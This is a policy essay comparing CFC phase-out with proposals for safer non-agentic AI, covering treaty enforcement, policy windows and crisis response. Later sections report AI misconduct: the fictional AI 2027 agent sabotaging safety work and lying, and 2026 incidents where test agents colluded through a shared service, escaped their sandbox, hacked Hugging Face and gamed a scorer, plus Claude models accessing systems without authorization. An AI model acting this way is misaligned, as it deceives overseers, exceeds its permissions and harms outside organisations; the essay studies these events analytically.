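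The precedent also has critics. When Tom Dlal celebrated the treaty's anniversary on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024, one reader replied that it was "an exceptionally easy problem to solve", because only a few plants made CFCs and they were very easy to replace. Jehn (2026), in *The success and failure of the Montreal Protocol*, also calls the problem relatively straightforward and says that the major producers backed a phase-out only after substitutes had been found. Both overstate how ready the substitutes were. Governments signed without a finished replacement for the most important uses, so in this respect the history is more encouraging for AI than the critics think. But refrigerants were an easier case in other respects.

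### Buyers often want the autonomy itself

People who bought refrigerators in 1985 wanted to keep food cold and didn't care which refrigerant did it, and HFC-134a later kept food just as cold. By contrast, many people who buy an AI agent want it to act without them, and that ability is a large part of what makes it risky.

*Did the Godfather of AI Just Invent a Mathematical Solution*, Bovell's introduction to an interview with Bengio, describes someone who asks an AI system to book a table at a restaurant that turns out to be full. A system focused only on the goal might hack the restaurant to get the table. The customer doesn't want that, but she does want the system to make a booking, which a non-agentic predictor wouldn't do.

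This weakens the premise that a working alternative reduces what people give up. Suppose an agent saves an office ten hours of work a week, four by working out what to do and six by doing it. A predictor that is equally good at working out what to do saves only four hours, so the office loses 60% of the time savings even if the predictor never makes a mistake. Hausenloy and colleagues recognise this problem when they say that connecting AI systems directly to the internet makes them more capable and more commercially attractive.

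Defenders can reply that many valuable uses don't need autonomy. A doctor who wants a second opinion on a scan will decide on the treatment herself, and a chemist who asks which molecule to test next can run the test himself. Ordinary software can also carry out routine steps, such as reordering paper when a predictor forecasts that the office will run out. An agreement could start with uses like these, as the early CFC bans started with sprays.

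Users also tend to exaggerate how badly they need a product. Jehn describes how American farmers resisted limits on methyl bromide, an ozone-destroying pesticide. The Protocol had made exceptions for essential uses, and the farmers' lobbyists got these extended to any use where a ban would cause "significant market disruption". This delayed the phase-out by several years, though the pesticide turned out to be fairly easy to replace. Companies may also find that they need agents less than they claim. But organised users can win exemptions even when a working alternative exists.

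### Keeping the riskier technology could bring power

A country that kept developing the most capable AI might gain far more than the slightly cheaper refrigerators a country got by continuing to use CFCs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that whoever built a superintelligence that did what they wanted might gain "unrivalled economic, military, or technological power". They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

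This weakens the premise that states resist restraint partly because of the benefits they would give up. If they mainly fear that a rival will get ahead, an alternative that lets them keep more of those benefits does little to change their minds, as in the two-party model.

The record of past treaties suggests that this is a serious problem. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed how comparable treaties end. No country has ever withdrawn from the ozone agreements. Treaties that limit military power have done worse:

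- Japan gave notice to end the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships.
- The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.
- North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.
- Russia suspended its part in New START, which limited nuclear arsenals, in 2023.

Economic rivalry, and not only military power, can break treaties. The United States has left the Paris climate agreement twice. According to Tech Policy Press's *After Paris what future AI summits must learn from climate change*, American politicians turned against the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, because it would have limited American emissions while leaving China free to burn coal.

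The penalties in AI treaty proposals are also much harsher than those for CFCs. The Montreal Protocol relied on trade restrictions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, has drafted a treaty that starts with sanctions but, if other methods fail, recognises a right to carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence (MIRI, *Summary*, 2026).

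Defenders of the comparison can answer that rivals have sometimes accepted strict limits on their power. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the first START treaty let American and Soviet inspectors stay around the clock at some of each other's facilities. A government also has less reason to race if it thinks it would lose control of what it built. But in these cases, inspections or fear of the technology would make restraint possible, and the safer alternative would only make it easier.

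Governments may also change their view of their interests. The essay *Notes from the other existential risk* notes that China, which climate campaigners long saw as an obstacle, now installs more renewable capacity than the rest of the world combined. This is encouraging, because a reluctant state came to want the substitute. But building solar farms doesn't oblige a country to close its coal plants, and a state that used safer AI in its hospitals could likewise keep a more dangerous system for its army.

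### A predictor can become part of an agent

The owner of a refrigerator can't turn HFC-134a into a CFC by using it differently. But a programmer can turn a non-agentic predictor into an agent by putting it in a loop. For example, a program for negotiating with a supplier might work like this:

1. The programmer writes down a goal, such as a 10% price cut.
2. The program generates possible next steps, such as 50 draft emails.
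3. It asks the predictor how likely the goal is after each one.
4. It sends the email with the highest probability.
5. It adds the supplier's reply to the record and goes back to the second step.

The program chooses the step x that maximizes P(G | h, x), the probability of reaching the goal G given the record so far, h, and that step. Suppose the predictor gives a polite request a 15% chance of success, an offer to order more 30%, and an email that invents a cheaper quote from a rival 55%. The program sends the invented quote. The predictor answered every question honestly and had no goal of its own, but the complete system pursues a goal and lies to achieve it. A more accurate predictor would make the system better at this.

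The loop weakens the assumption that the alternative stays safer once people have adopted it. The claim that an alternative reduces what people give up still holds, because the loop makes the alternative more useful. The loop also makes an agreement easier to break, because a state that had legally built a very capable predictor might need only a short program to turn it into a capable agent. Bengio and colleagues exclude agents built on top of the Predictor from their safety case.

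A developer could reduce the danger by keeping the predictor on its own computers and selling only its answers. LawZero's guardrail could block answers that would make a specified harm more likely. This might stop a customer from building a dangerous agent, but the developer, or a government with power over it, could still remove the guardrail. Defenders can also argue that the loop would make a poor agent, since scoring 50 emails at every step is slower than training a system to write one good email. That is plausible, but someone would have to measure the handicap.

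Some researchers want to build agents from separate parts. Hausenloy and colleagues mention an apparently safer design, the Open Agency model, which separates a system's model of the world from its planning and acting. So adding a loop to a predictor doesn't always defeat the predictor's purpose. The danger depends on which actions the loop can take and who checks them.

Nuclear power is a closer comparison than refrigerants here. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, one of the people behind the MIRI treaty describes access to nuclear power as compensation for countries that give up nuclear weapons. But a civil nuclear programme can help a country build a bomb, so the International Atomic Energy Agency has to inspect it. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002, and the inspectors confirmed the violations afterwards. Countries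 can therefore agree to allow one technology and ban a closely related one, but they need inspections for as long as the agreement lasts, and they would need them for predictors too.

### Models are easy to copy, but chips are hard to make

A few companies made CFCs in large plants and shipped them across borders, where customs officers could stop them. Secret production also left traces in the air. Jehn reports that levels of some banned substances began to rise slowly in the mid-2010s, and that countries had largely dealt with the problem by 2020.

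An AI model is a set of numbers, called weights, that its developer adjusts during training. Anyone who obtains the weights can copy them like any other file. Anyone can already download DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two of the models that Scher and colleagues use to illustrate their proposed limits. Old refrigerators leak CFCs for years but eventually wear out, whereas a copied file can last indefinitely.

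Having a safer AI design ready may not make agreement easier. Even if parties give up little by switching to it, each gains little from signing an agreement if its rivals can secretly keep the riskier design.

The usual answer is to control the specialised chips that developers need to train advanced AI. In *The architecture of the threshold*, Baxter proposes limiting the size of training runs through a treaty modelled on the Montreal Protocol, and argues that the chips are physical, costly and made in few places. In 2023, Hausenloy and colleagues cited an estimate that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could gather enough computing power to train a leading model.

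#### What inspectors could check

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs would need no permission. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

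Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through supply records, electricity use and whistleblowers, and would track new chips from the factory. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips to check whether companies were training new models or running old ones, because methods for checking remotely are still at an early stage. The treaty would also ban some AI research. Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce the ban partly through interviews, since probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

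They say the scheme would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, but accept that better algorithms could undermine it. The computing power needed for a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take less than 10^22 after a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without permission.

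The limit on chips has the same problem. Sixteen chips that each perform 10^15 useful operations a second would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. After three years of improvements in algorithms, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about four weeks. This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as chips. They also admit that the scheme focuses on training, so it would need more invasive controls if someone had already trained a model that was dangerous to run.

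#### Checking the kind of system

These limits are based on how much computing power went into training a system, but an agreement based on a safer alternative would also have to check what kind of system it was. This treaty would ban a predictor trained with 10^25 FLOP, but an agent trained with 10^23 FLOP might get approval. The treaty does offer a starting point, because inspectors would check that monitored training runs used only approved methods, and negotiators could add a method such as LawZero's to the approved list.

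Nobody has shown that inspectors could reliably confirm that a developer had followed a safer design. Inspectors who checked only a predictor's training would miss a loop added around the finished predictor. The loop needs very little computing power, so a customer could run it on a laptop and send questions to a predictor in another country.

Wasil and colleagues show what can go wrong without inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. The United States rejected one proposal for checking compliance because it was concerned about proprietary information. AI companies would probably raise the same concern if inspectors asked to see their training code.

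#### A safer design as the way out

A strict limit on computing power would also prevent anyone from building the safer alternative at the scale Bengio wants. Finke's paper suggests a way to deal with this by discussing the conditions under which countries might relax limits on AI. It also reports that some people see the lack of agreement on these conditions as a barrier to any treaty.

One condition Finke considers is that researchers have developed a provably safe class of AI that provides a significant fraction of the economic benefit of unrestricted AI. The safer design then wouldn't have to exist when countries sign, as long as they believed that someone could build it later and that restraint wouldn't mean giving up the benefits for ever. This defends the agreement argument well and fits what happened with CFCs in 1987, but it is a better argument for a credible research programme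 than for finishing a product before negotiations begin.

### AI risk is harder to measure

Scientists could measure how much ozone had disappeared and trace the loss to chlorine from CFCs. They disagreed about early forecasts, but better measurements had settled most of the argument by 1988.

No instrument similarly measures the chance of an AI catastrophe. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks, so most put the chance below 10%. Schwab wants governments to set legally binding limits on specific AI capabilities, but accepts that these limits are hard to set because the systems change so quickly.

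Smaller incidents don't settle the question either. Finke notes that it can be unclear whether to attribute an incident to the AI system, its user, its owner or its manufacturer. One database recorded 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 to malicious actors. If a criminal uses an agent to steal money, one government may conclude that agents are dangerous, while another may conclude that it should catch more criminals. Finke also points out that a quiet period under restrictions would be weak evidence that more powerful systems were safe.

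The price estimates from the 1980s suggest that evidence of harm, rather than cheaper substitutes, made the CFC treaty possible. If so, a safer AI design wouldn't produce an agreement by itself.

Defenders of the comparison can reply that governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before scientists had established what caused the ozone hole. A cheap enough design would also appeal to governments that doubt the danger. Center for Humane Technology's *From Ozone to AI* draws on an interview with the atmospheric scientist Susan Solomon to argue that people act on a crisis when it feels personal, perceptible and practical. A safer design would do little to make AI risk feel personal or perceptible, but it would give people something practical to ask for.

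### Could AI companies profit from the change?

DuPont expected to charge higher prices for the substitutes than for CFCs and to face fewer competitors. Jehn adds that CFC makers sold many other products, so they could give up CFCs more easily than oil companies could give up oil.

Leading AI developers depend on AI to different degrees. Google could lose its AI agents and still have a large advertising business, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell little besides AI. DuPont was making little from the main CFCs, but Bengio says AI companies hope to profit quickly from agents. So a predictor that protected customers from most of the loss of giving up agents might not protect the companies that sell them. This weakens the claim that an alternative reduces what companies give up, even when it does reduce what their customers give up.

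A company might support a ban on agents if it would make more money under the ban. Suppose it makes a profit of 20 from agents. While agents remained legal, it could make 8 from a safer design, because most customers would prefer agents. With agents banned, it might make 15 from the safer design, which is still less than 20. But if few rivals could make the safer design, the company might raise its prices and make 25, which would give it a reason to lobby for the ban, as DuPont did.

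Advocates hope the safer design will be cheap and widely available so that many countries can accept it, but a company would profit most if few others could supply it. A frontier-scale predictor would probably be expensive to train, which would limit competition. However, if a publicly funded organisation such as LawZero gave its design away, customers would gain and companies would have less reason to campaign for the design.

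Regulation can make safety profitable in other ways. Grey and Segerie compare AI with medicines. Drug companies compete intensely to reach the market, but they rarely cut back on safety because regulators would reject the drug and injured patients could sue. A safer alternative could strengthen this pressure. Bovell argues that once a technical solution exists, an unsafe system becomes "more a choice a company has made". A court could then ask why the company hadn't chosen the safer design.

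### Where AI may be easier

People can replace software much faster than refrigerators. Much of the equipment that used CFCs had to wear out or be converted before its owners could switch. A company that provides AI over the internet can change the model for all its customers in a day. If the new model couldn't act on their behalf, customers might need months to reorganise their work, but nobody would have to rebuild a factory.

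The same speed also makes it harder for a safer design to keep up. CFC-12 didn't improve while chemists looked for a replacement, so a substitute that matched it in 1990 still matched it in 1996. AI agents keep improving, and a predictor that does most of what they do today may do much less of what they can do in two years. The performance lost by choosing the safer design could therefore grow while researchers are trying to reduce it. A ban on more capable agents would prevent this, but the agreement would again have to come first.

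Finke also contrasts AI's rapid, exponential growth with the slow loss of ozone. Governments had time to wait two years between the Vienna Convention, which set no limits on CFCs, and the Montreal Protocol, which did. Finke recommends that an AI agreement impose limits from the start and leave countries to decide later how to lift them.

The small number of leading developers is a clearer advantage. Another reader of Dlal's post pointed out that only a handful of laboratories had frontier models, so a government could pause them fairly easily for a while. But this advantage may be brief. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that somebody else might catch up a couple of years into a pause by both countries.

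Some of these developers are also more open to restraint than the CFC makers were at first. Finke reports that at the 2026 World Economic Forum, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind favoured a slower pace, though they doubted that an international agreement was feasible. The CFC industry was still opposing limits in the early 1980s.

Sharing the benefits could also be cheaper with AI than it was with CFCs. Developing countries needed a fund to help them buy equipment that didn't use CFCs. Hausenloy and colleagues expect that their proposed laboratory could give every member its scientific results at little or no extra cost. Countries could also copy a safer model once somebody had paid to train it, although they would still need chips and electricity to run it.

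The table gives a judgement of how much each difference damages the agreement argument.

| Difference | Part of the argument affected | How serious |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers want autonomy | An alternative reduces what people give up | Serious for agents that do whole jobs; slight where users want an answer |
| More capable AI brings power over rivals | Resistance comes partly from lost benefits | Very serious between rival states; a cheaper design barely reduces it |
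| A predictor can become part of an agent | The alternative stays safer after adoption | Serious; guardrails help only if the developer keeps them |
| Models are easy to copy and hard to inspect | Cheaper restraint leads to an agreement | Serious; chip controls help, but better algorithms weaken them and they don't identify agents |
| AI risk is harder to measure | Cheaper restraint leads to an agreement | Serious, though a low cost makes agreement possible with less certainty |
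| AI companies may not profit from the switch | An alternative reduces what companies give up | Moderate; rules and liability could change what is profitable |
| Agents keep improving | An alternative reduces what people give up | Serious without limits on agents; moderate once limits are in place |

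## Why preparation could matter after an incident

The differences between CFCs and AI mostly weaken the argument that preparing safer designs makes agreement easier. The argument that it makes crisis response easier depends more on timing, because it assumes that during the short period when an incident makes change possible, companies and governments can adopt only what is ready.

### Problems, solutions and politics

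Political scientists call such a period a policy window. The best-known account of how one opens is John Kingdon's, from 1984. He thought three things had to coincide: people pay attention to a problem, experts have worked out a solution, and politicians have the motive and opportunity to adopt it (Cairney and Zahariadis, *Multiple streams analysis*, 2016).

Suppose a lorry falls through a bridge just before a local election. If engineers have already designed and costed a replacement, the councillors can approve it that month. If the design takes two years, the councillors may have turned to another issue by then, such as the hospital.

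Attention can shift in days, but a proposal for major change usually takes much longer to develop. It passes between researchers, officials and interest groups, who change it until enough of them find it workable and affordable. Successful advocates therefore finish their proposals first and wait for a suitable problem, though most opportunities for change pass before anyone uses them.

Cairney and Zahariadis argue that attention to a problem may last only if policymakers know that a solution exists. A ready alternative might therefore also keep the policy window open for longer.

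The economist Milton Friedman put a similar idea more bluntly in his 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). He wrote that only a crisis produces real change, and that when one occurs, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He thought his job was to keep alternatives available until politicians needed them.

Friedman was an advocate describing his own work, and his record was mixed. His book listed fourteen government activities he considered unjustified. Twenty years later, the United States had ended only one, military conscription, and had moved further from his principles in many of the others. He also thought experience, such as inflation and the Vietnam War, had changed people's minds more than books had.

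### What later research supports

Cairney and Zahariadis cite a review that found 311 studies applying Kingdon's account between 2000 and 2014, covering at least 65 countries. But they say few of these studies go into much depth or stay faithful to his concepts, and they ask whether the concepts are too flexible to test. Every law that passed was drafted by somebody, so studying only those laws can't show whether having a draft ready helped. Comparing similar crises with and without a prepared solution would be more useful.

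Zahariadis's study of privatisation comes a little closer to this. The British government wanted to sell several nationalised industries, but technical feasibility was less of an obstacle for telecoms than for the railways. This suggests that even when a government is willing to act, it matters how workable the solution is.

The evidence that disasters lead to change at all is weaker. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) covered 10,976 natural hazard events in 85 countries over eight years. Countries that suffered more events, or more deaths and damage, generally didn't improve their policies for reducing disaster risk any more than others did. This was still true after accounting for income, the policies each country started with and the type of hazard.

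People already know a good deal about preparing for floods and earthquakes, so a shortage of solutions probably wasn't the main obstacle to change. The study is therefore a reason not to assume that a serious incident and a prepared answer will produce change. However, the study's average can hide exceptions, and an AI incident differs from an earthquake because governments can regulate the company responsible.

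Having several competing proposals can also be a problem. Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows*, which draws on a summary of Kingdon's book, lists reasons why policy windows close: the crisis passes, key people leave, the problem seems to have been fixed, or no single alternative emerges. If one group of experts recommends Scientist AI after an incident, another recommends narrow tools and a third wants agents with readable reasoning, a minister may decide to wait until they agree.

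### Can the alternative arrive in time?

For companies to switch to a safer design while the window is open, the remaining work has to fit inside it:

research + testing + scaling + switching ≤ length of the window

Suppose an accident opens a window of nine months. The table gives three alternatives, with invented numbers of months for each stage.

| Alternative | Research | Testing | Scaling | Switching | Total | In time? |
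|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A non-agentic system that exists only on paper | 18 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 36 | No |
| The same system after a successful prototype | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 12 | No |
| An agent with readable reasoning that already runs at scale | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Yes |

The prototype saves two years of work, but the system still isn't ready before the window closes. Three more months of preparation would bring the total down to nine and make the system available in time. Nobody knows in advance how long a window will last. If windows of 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 months are equally likely, the 12-month alternative has a 40% chance of being ready in time and the 36-month alternative has none. Reducing the 12 months to nine raises the chance to 60%, and reducing them to six raises it to 80%.

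Developers can also save time by overlapping two stages, as DuPont did when it planned a factory for HFC-134a before it had all the test results. If they tested and scaled up the 12-month system at the same time, they would finish in 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 months. But they would be building a large AI system before they had finished testing it, shortly after an accident with another one.

The condition favours options that need the least change, such as a fallback model or a guardrail. In a crisis, people may therefore adopt a quick safeguard even if a slower alternative would be much safer.

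### A deadline for something that doesn't exist yet

The main reply to the timing problem is that governments can use the window to adopt a binding timetable and complete the switch later. They adopted one for CFCs before anyone was selling a replacement for the main refrigerants.

For example, eight months after the accident, a parliament might pass a law that bans the riskier design from month 48. If developers then start work on the 36-month alternative, they finish in month 44. The public may have forgotten the accident by then, but the ban still gives developers a reason to finish. On this view, the second premise of the crisis argument is wrong as stated, because a government can commit to something nobody has prepared.

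A timetable still depends on some preparation. Legislators need a reason to believe 36 months is enough, and early research can provide one. If they are only guessing, companies can say the deadline is impossible, and nobody will be able to show otherwise.

The deadline also has to hold after attention moves elsewhere. AI companies could lobby for exemptions, as American farmers did over methyl bromide. If developers expect the government to give in, they have little reason to pay for the substitute, and its absence at month 48 will be a good argument for an extension.

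A more serious problem for AI is that companies would keep using the riskier design for four years while it became more capable. A government could reduce this danger by ordering a temporary halt, or by requiring the two-month alternative until the better one was ready. For the second option, advocates would need a stopgap that works now and a credible plan for its replacement, which is much less to prepare than a finished frontier-scale system.

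### Four incidents and the treaties that followed

Four well-known crises give some idea of when an incident leads to an international agreement.

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Very little radiation escaped, but around 140,000 people left their homes. American regulators changed their rules on operator training and emergency planning, and the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Other countries studied the accident and made some changes, but did not negotiate a treaty.

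The explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 spread radioactive material across Europe. The Soviet Union said nothing until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, governments agreed on two conventions, one on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents and one on helping countries that suffer them. The Soviet Union was already a member of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose staff included nuclear experts and lawyers who could draft a treaty.

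The third case is the ozone hole, which scientists reported two years before the Montreal Protocol.

After COVID-19 spread around the world, governments decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty. They took more than three years to finish it. The 2025 agreement has no direct means of enforcement, the United States has not joined, and countries still had to settle how to share samples of dangerous pathogens.

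These cases suggest five conditions that help an incident lead to an agreement: an existing institution, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, compatible political interests and an available solution. The entries below are rough judgements.

| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Ozone hole | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institution that could bring states together | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
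| Clear cause | Yes | Yes | Only after the treaty | Disputed |
| Harm across borders | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compatible interests | Little reason to act together | Mostly | Mostly, by 1987 | Weak |
| Available solution | National reforms | Treaty rules | Partly | Vaccines came quickly; treaty terms didn't |
| International result | No treaty | Two conventions in five months | Binding limits in two years | Weak treaty after more than three years |

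An available solution is only one of the five conditions, and the comparison can't show how much it matters. Five conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 32 ways, and four cases cover at most four of those combinations. The cases also may not be typical, because they are ones that people remember and often mention when they discuss AI. Anyone who judges whether interests were compatible in 1986 already knows that governments reached an agreement, which may influence the judgment.

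All four crises also had a suitable institution, so they don't show what happens without one. The argument for its importance is that Cold War enemies would otherwise have struggled to agree on who should host the talks. This is plausible, and even the Mine Ban Treaty, which governments negotiated unusually fast, took 14 months. But an institution isn't enough. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, which received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, the IAEA produced only a non-binding action plan.

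### Ready policies and ready technologies

The Chernobyl case is a good example of preparation, but not of preparing a safer technology. The two conventions set out what governments should do after a nuclear accident. They didn't require different reactors, so a government could accept them without closing any power stations.

COVID-19 was nearly the reverse. Companies developed vaccines quickly, but the international scheme for distributing them fell short because wealthy countries bought much of the supply for themselves.

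A government that wanted companies to replace their AI agents would need both. It wouldn't need a new design to order companies to report accidents or suspend an unsafe model. But if hospitals depended on agents to buy their medicines, a long suspension would disrupt care, and officials would have a reason to play down the incident. A safer system that could do the same work would make the suspension easier to keep in place.

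In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) proposes that AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies file plans in advance with a public authority, explaining what they would do in particular scenarios. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. For example, it might find that a hospital group planned to move to a rival developer's agents if its own failed, while that rival planned to suspend its agents after the same kind of accident.

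Mengesha argues that AI can't follow older industries, which built much of their ability to coordinate by learning from accidents over decades, because AI could do more damage and leave less time to respond. He suggests that participants could put up money they would lose if they failed to carry out their plans. Committing in advance would help after an ambiguous incident, because companies would already have said what evidence would make them act. But he expects companies to resist, since precise plans limit their freedom and expose their choices between safety and speed.

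This registry, which is still a proposal, could reveal that nobody has a safer design, though it wouldn't create one. A company's plan to switch to a safer system within two months is worthless if the company can't name that system.

### A company that retreats to a safer design

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025), a fictional scenario, illustrates much of what a retreat would require. In it, a leading American company, OpenBrain, has a new agent, Agent-4, that speeds up AI research by a factor of 70. Researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. For instance, it does better on some safety research tasks when they disturb its internal activity, which suggests it had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work.

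An employee leaks a memo about this evidence to the press in October 2027. The evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. In one of the scenario's two endings, a committee of company leaders and government officials votes 6–4 to slow down. Further investigation shows that Agent-4 has been lying, so the company shuts it down and returns to an older model. It then trains Safer-1, which has to reason in English that people can read.

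Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people can see what it is planning. It speeds up research only 20-fold, so it takes a week to do what Agent-4 could do in two days.

OpenBrain didn't have Safer-1 ready before the crisis, but it had much of what it needed to build it:

- an older model that could take over at once
- tests that could detect signs of sabotage, and weaker models to read the agents' messages
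- outside researchers who could join within weeks
- a committee with the power to slow the company down
- knowledge of how to build models that reason in English, as models did in 2025

With these in place, the company trains Safer-1 in about a month, but AI does most of the research. In the scenario, the older model was speeding up progress by a factor of about 25 in August. If safety research sped up as much, a month would equal about two years of ordinary work. A company without that help would need those two years, or would have to do most of the work before the incident.

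The retreat also lets the Chinese competitor catch up by December. OpenBrain recovers its lead because the US president forces five other American companies to give it most of their computing power, raising its share of the world's total from 20% to 50%. China wants both countries to slow down, but they fail to reach a deal that month. In this story, a safer design helps one company respond to a crisis, while competition with a rival state continues.

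Kokotajlo and colleagues first wrote an ending in which the company keeps racing, because that seemed most plausible to them. They then looked for the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point, though they don't recommend this course. The scenario is therefore useful for working out what a retreat would require, but it isn't evidence that a real company would choose one.

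### Warnings that come too late or teach the wrong lesson

The first premise of the crisis argument may fail because no useful warning comes. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), from the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligent AI wouldn't make a clumsy takeover attempt that people could stop. By the time the danger was obvious, it would be too late to switch to a safer design.

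There are reasons to expect earlier warnings. Current AI systems are very good at some tasks and poor at others, so one might begin something harmful that it can't finish. Developers also replace models often, and a system that expected to lose its goals in retraining might act before it was capable enough to succeed. But these are guesses about future systems, and an earlier warning would be easier to dismiss because it would come from a weaker system.

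People may also dispute what the incident means. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that AI systems have already lied and tried to escape in tests, and that the public barely reacted. The behaviour was rare, and many of the tests were artificial. Each new incident may also be only slightly worse than the last, so people may never all agree that something has changed.

Even a disaster that everyone takes seriously can lead to the wrong response if people blame one careless or malicious actor. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might say that the world needed more powerful AI to defend itself. Anthropic made a similar argument in 2025, after attackers used its Claude model to carry out a hacking campaign. It said that the abilities that helped the attackers also made Claude crucial for defence. Governments could likewise treat the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI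 company Hugging Face in July 2026 as one developer's security failure. They would then think that a safer alternative to agents solved a different problem.

These doubts limit what faster preparation can achieve. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a serious warning comes in time, a 50% chance that governments then see agents in general as the problem, and a 60% chance that the window is long enough for the safer design. The chance that all three happen is 15%. If speeding up the design raised the last figure to 80%, the combined chance would rise to only 20%.

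COVID-19 also shows that a large crisis may not lead to action even when a remedy is available. Before the pandemic, some biosecurity experts wanted to restrict research that makes viruses more dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares think a ban would have had little downside, because few researchers do this work and, in their view, it has brought little benefit. Nobody established whether a laboratory accident had caused the pandemic, but they argue that even a small chance of it should have been enough to justify a ban. In August 2025 they wrote that the research was continuing around the world with few restrictions, and that the issue had become more political.

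Their example of a crisis that did lead to drastic action is not much more reassuring. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to them. Some American officials had already wanted to do this, and the attacks gave them an opportunity. A prepared idea can therefore be adopted even when it doesn't fit the crisis. After an AI accident, a company with a plan for more powerful defensive agents could have the same advantage over researchers whose safer design was a better response but needed another year of work.

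## What companies and governments did after the AI incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of several organisations while developers were testing the agents. These incidents were an early test of the argument that preparing safer designs in advance makes it easier to respond to a crisis. Companies stopped work and governments began to talk, but nobody had a finished replacement for agents.

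### The attack on Hugging Face

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some of the safeguards it uses for customers to measure the models' full ability. It also tried to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other.

In its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI attributes the attack partly to tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. They found a shared service where they could leave messages for one another, and on 8 July they reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they obtained some internal data and downloaded four private collections of code.

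METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

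OpenAI and METR disagree about what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to the test. METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers but wrongly expected the automated scorer to check how they had got them. In METR's view, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR's version is more worrying because it describes hundreds of agents cooperating to deceive whoever was checking them. But METR relied heavily on AI systems to read the records, which it says were often unreliable.

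OpenAI had several chances to stop the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An agent left its first message for other agents on 12 May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to unusual activity, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the shared service. It shut the service down, rebuilt it and resumed testing two days later. OpenAI didn't notice the later activity until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in. OpenAI could have prevented the attack without a new kind of AI by acting on the June alert.

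### Other breaches, and what the companies blamed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside testing environment was mistakenly connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told the models it was not. The models may have explained away signs that the systems they were attacking were real. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate case in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test that deliberately gave it internet access.

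The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. The Australian government said an OpenAI agent had breached a health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

Both companies traced the behaviour partly to training that rewards an agent for getting results. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and was rewarded, which made it more likely to do similar things again. Anthropic tested this explanation by training a model in 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. Several of Anthropic's public models and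 the same model before this training behaved much better.

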